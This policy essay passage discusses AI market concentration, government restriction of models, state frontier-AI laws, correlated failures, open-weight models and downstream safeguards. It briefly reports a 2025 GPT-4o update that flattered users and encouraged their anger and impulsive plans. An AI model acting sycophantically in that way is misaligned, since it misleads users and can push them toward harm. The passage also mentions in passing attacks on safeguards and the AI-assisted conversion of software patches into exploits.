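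Earlier in the year, the Department of Defense had already labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). There is no proof that the order was retaliation, but the secrecy makes it hard to rule out.

On 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI could hardly have refused after seeing what happened to Anthropic. It describes a hypothetical case in which the White House secretly gives one political party early access to a new model before an election and withholds it from the other. The Center is a left-leaning opponent of the administration,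 but the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also describes the system as involuntary licensing. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) reports that the government had still not published its framework for reviewing models in October.

These objections are mostly about how the government used its power. Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants this done through a transparent process set out in law. The Center for American Progress would let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to public disclosure and court review. Such limits might delay an emergency order by a few days, which seems worth it to make political abuse harder.

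Using the power often could also weaken it. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that restrictions on American models could help Chinese competitors. A business that loses its model overnight has a reason to switch to an open-weight one that nobody can take away, and once it has switched, the next order won't affect it.

### Laws that apply to the largest developers

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also lean on concentration. They use the same two thresholds, which Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* sets out for California and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* for New York:

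- A frontier developer is one that has trained a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.
- A large frontier developer is one that also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. California counts the revenue of affiliated companies too.

Most of the duties in SB 53 apply only to large frontier developers, and New York likewise requires them to publish safety protocols. New York originally defined large developers by computing power, but an amendment replaced that with California's revenue test, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. California legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits in response to opposition, according to a State Assembly bill analysis.

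OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are all large enough to be covered, so the laws currently apply to the companies behind nearly all use of the big assistants. Dividing the market among more large companies would barely change that. For example, if AI developers together earned $50 billion a year, 99 companies could split it equally and each would still exceed the revenue threshold.

The laws would cover much less AI use if people moved to apps that small companies build on other developers' models. Companies that only use, host, license or build on someone else's model do not count as frontier developers, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). If a quarter of the visits to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude moved to apps running open-weight models, the share of visits going to products run by covered companies would fall from 93 percent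 to about 70 percent (0.75 × 93). These laws would not require anything of the apps' operators, who can see what users are doing. The models' developers might still have duties, but they cannot see that activity.

Models that people run at home are also mostly too small to qualify. A common rule of thumb puts the computing needed to train a model at six operations per parameter for each token of training text. The most common uncensored models have about 8 billion parameters. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 model of that size on about 15 trillion tokens:

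6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 7 × 10²³ operations

Frontier AI laws are deliberately aimed at disasters. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. Such laws therefore do little about casual misuse such as fake nudes, where people's habit of using familiar products probably protects them most.

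### One fault, many users

Concentration also means that a company's mistakes reach more people, although one decision by the company can end them. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that its automated tests and trials with users had gone well, although some expert testers had thought the model seemed slightly off. OpenAI began restoring the old version three days after the update.

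A simple calculation shows what concentration changes here. Suppose a billion people use AI and every product has a 1 percent chance of a serious fault in any month:

| Market | Chance of at least one fault | People affected by each fault |
|---|---|---|
| One product | 1% | 1 billion |
| Ten equal products that fail independently | 9.6% | 100 million |

In both markets, faults reach an average of 10 million people per month. With one product, faults are rarer, but each affects far more people. That makes little difference if the harm to each person adds up, but a great deal if people need a working alternative. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that AI is becoming integral to critical infrastructure in the United States faster than safeguards against its risks. Hospitals and power companies that all depended on one model could lose it at the same time, as Fable's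 customers did in June, although Anthropic's other models kept working then.

Ten brands may all run on the same model, so they will not necessarily fail independently. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) found that sharing an algorithm can lead to worse decisions overall even when nothing goes wrong. They modelled two firms hiring from the same group of applicants. Each firm can rank the applicants itself or use a shared algorithm that is more accurate. Each may do better by choosing the algorithm, yet the two firms together can end up with worse hires than if both had used their own judgement. This can happen because firms that share a ranking also share its mistakes, so neither can spot a good applicant whom the other has underrated.

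Hiring differs from chatbot safety, but the result is a reason not to judge each product separately. If every company chose the model that best refused harmful requests in tests, an attacker who found one weakness could use it everywhere. Policy could address this by requiring large providers to maintain a tested backup and to release updates gradually, so that a fault found among the first 1 percent of users could be fixed before the update reached everyone else.

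### Speech, privacy and competition

A few companies that decide what a billion people may ask also have great power over what those people can read and write. Monitoring for misuse means storing and sometimes reading private conversations. Anthropic required customers' Fable data to be kept for 30 days to help it investigate attacks on its safeguards, and acknowledged that this had a real downside with customers. It also set Fable's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless.

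People who object to such rules can use another provider or run a model themselves, so the companies' power is not complete. But if safety policy relied on dominant products, policymakers would have a reason to make leaving harder, which would make the objection much more serious. Laws could limit what user data providers keep and give users a real way to appeal bans. They could not remove the conflict entirely, since OpenAI could report the Florida man only because it could read what he wrote.

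Competition may improve safety where customers want it. A bank choosing a chatbot will probably pay for one that doesn't leak its data or invent figures, and some users left ChatGPT for Claude over OpenAI's defence agreement. But the person in a fake nude picture is usually not a customer of the company whose product made it. Customers who notice safeguards against such misuse may mainly find them annoying. Anthropic wrote that many users had complained that Fable's safeguards were too broad. Competition therefore protects a product's users more than the people they harm, which is a good reason for a legal minimum that applies to every competitor.

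Open-weight models are also worth protecting because researchers can examine them freely and defenders can run them without a provider's permission. Truth on the Market advocates a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools can spread. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls banning open models a terrible idea, but argues that their developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks before release. These positions are compatible because a developer can test an open-weight model or filter its training data before releasing the model.

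US courts may block even modest duties of this kind. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that recent Supreme Court rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

### Resilience instead of control

Some researchers think policymakers should focus less on who can use which model and more on how well society copes with misuse. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They favour many kinds of defence, and say resilience is the most neglected and must become central.

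Narayanan and Kapoor had made part of the case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. When someone asks a model to write a persuasive email, the request may not show whether the email is for marketing or for a scam. An email service is better placed to stop the scam because it can check the sender, the links and the thousands of other people who received the same message. They also argue that restricting powerful AI to a few companies can make society more fragile by creating single points of failure.

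This view fits the evidence on open-weight models better than relying on ChatGPT's popularity does. If good open-weight models are only months behind the best models and anyone can copy them, defences have to work against people who never use a moderated product.

Those who fear rare but severe misuse reply that society could not recover from some harms. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) imagined a technology that let almost anyone cause mass destruction, so that a very small number of people willing to use it would be enough for catastrophe. If society's defences stop 99 percent of attempts, 100 out of 10,000 attempted frauds succeed, and banks can absorb the losses. But one out of 100 terrorist attempts to release an engineered virus would also succeed, and it could kill millions.

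The disagreement is largely about whether AI will make such attacks easy and whether defences can improve as quickly. The risk of an engineered pandemic seems to justify considerable sacrifice to keep the most dangerous abilities out of circulation. That supports controlling particular models, but it gives little support to relying on a few popular products, because someone planning mass murder has every reason to look beyond them. In the invented figures for determined misuse, starting on well-moderated products prevented only seven successes per 1,000 attempts.

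The two sides' strategies also partly depend on each other. Keeping the best models closed for a few months helps only if hospitals and governments use the time to prepare, and Kapoor and colleagues themselves write that slowing change can provide valuable time. OpenAI's foundation has pledged $25 billion for resilience work, according to Woollaston's *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (2026), but the pledge is not yet evidence that anyone has become safer.

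### Safeguards that work wherever the model runs

Several measures can stop harm even when the person used an uncensored model on a laptop. Each works at a later step, where the person needs something other than an answer from a chatbot:

| Measure | What the person still needs | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Screening DNA orders | Genetic material | Companies that make DNA |
| Patching software | A flaw that is still open | Software makers and their customers |
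| Takedown duties | An audience | Social networks and websites |
| Duties on hosts and payment firms | A website, computing power or a way to be paid | Hosting companies, banks and card networks |

Companies that make DNA to order can check orders against the genes of dangerous organisms. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) used AI to redesign harmful proteins and found that screening software missed many of the new versions. After an update, the software caught about 97 percent of those most likely to still work. But screening helps only if companies do it well. In a test described in 2024, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt placed disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 of 38 companies filled them. The technology looks promising, but voluntary screening has gaps, and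 some attacks don't require ordering DNA.

Patching has the longest record. In March 2017, Microsoft released a fix for the flaw behind the WannaCry attack, two months before the attack spread around the world. The attack still disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. Britain's National Audit Office found that the infected organisations were running unpatched or unsupported software and could have protected themselves fairly simply. A fix works against any attacker with any model, but only once people install it. The delay between a fix's release and its installation is becoming more dangerous, since GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox's published fixes into working attacks before users had received them.

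Takedown duties depend heavily on enforcement. Qiwei and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, posted 50 AI-generated nude images on X and reported half as copyright violations and half as non-consensual nudity. X removed all 25 images reported for copyright within 25 hours, but none of the others within three weeks. The images were similar, but American copyright law gave X a strong legal reason to act quickly. The TAKE IT DOWN Act now requires platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request. The experiment is small and predates the Act, but it is good evidence that a legal duty can change what a platform does. A takedown duty cannot help with images that people never publish, and a victim has to find an image before reporting it.

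Payment firms can be effective at curbing harmful sales because there are few of them. Levchenko and colleagues (2011) bought goods advertised in spam for *Click Trajectories* and found that a handful of banks processed payments for 95 percent of the medicines, software and fake luxury goods on offer. Spammers could replace a web address in minutes but took far longer to find a new bank. Cutting off payments could also hurt nudify sites that charge for pictures, but not free models that people run at home.

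Hosts might also check customers who rent large amounts of computing power to run uncensored models. Nobody appears to have tested how much misuse this would prevent. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after a developer publishes a model's weights, but only at the right chokepoints.

Such measures make safety depend on a few companies in other markets instead of a few chatbot companies. Cloudflare serves 58 percent of nudify sites, which makes it a useful place to intervene, but it also has power over everyone else it serves. Payment firms have already shown the risk of this power. In July 2025, they pressured the game store itch.io into removing thousands of adult games from its search results, including many that broke no law.
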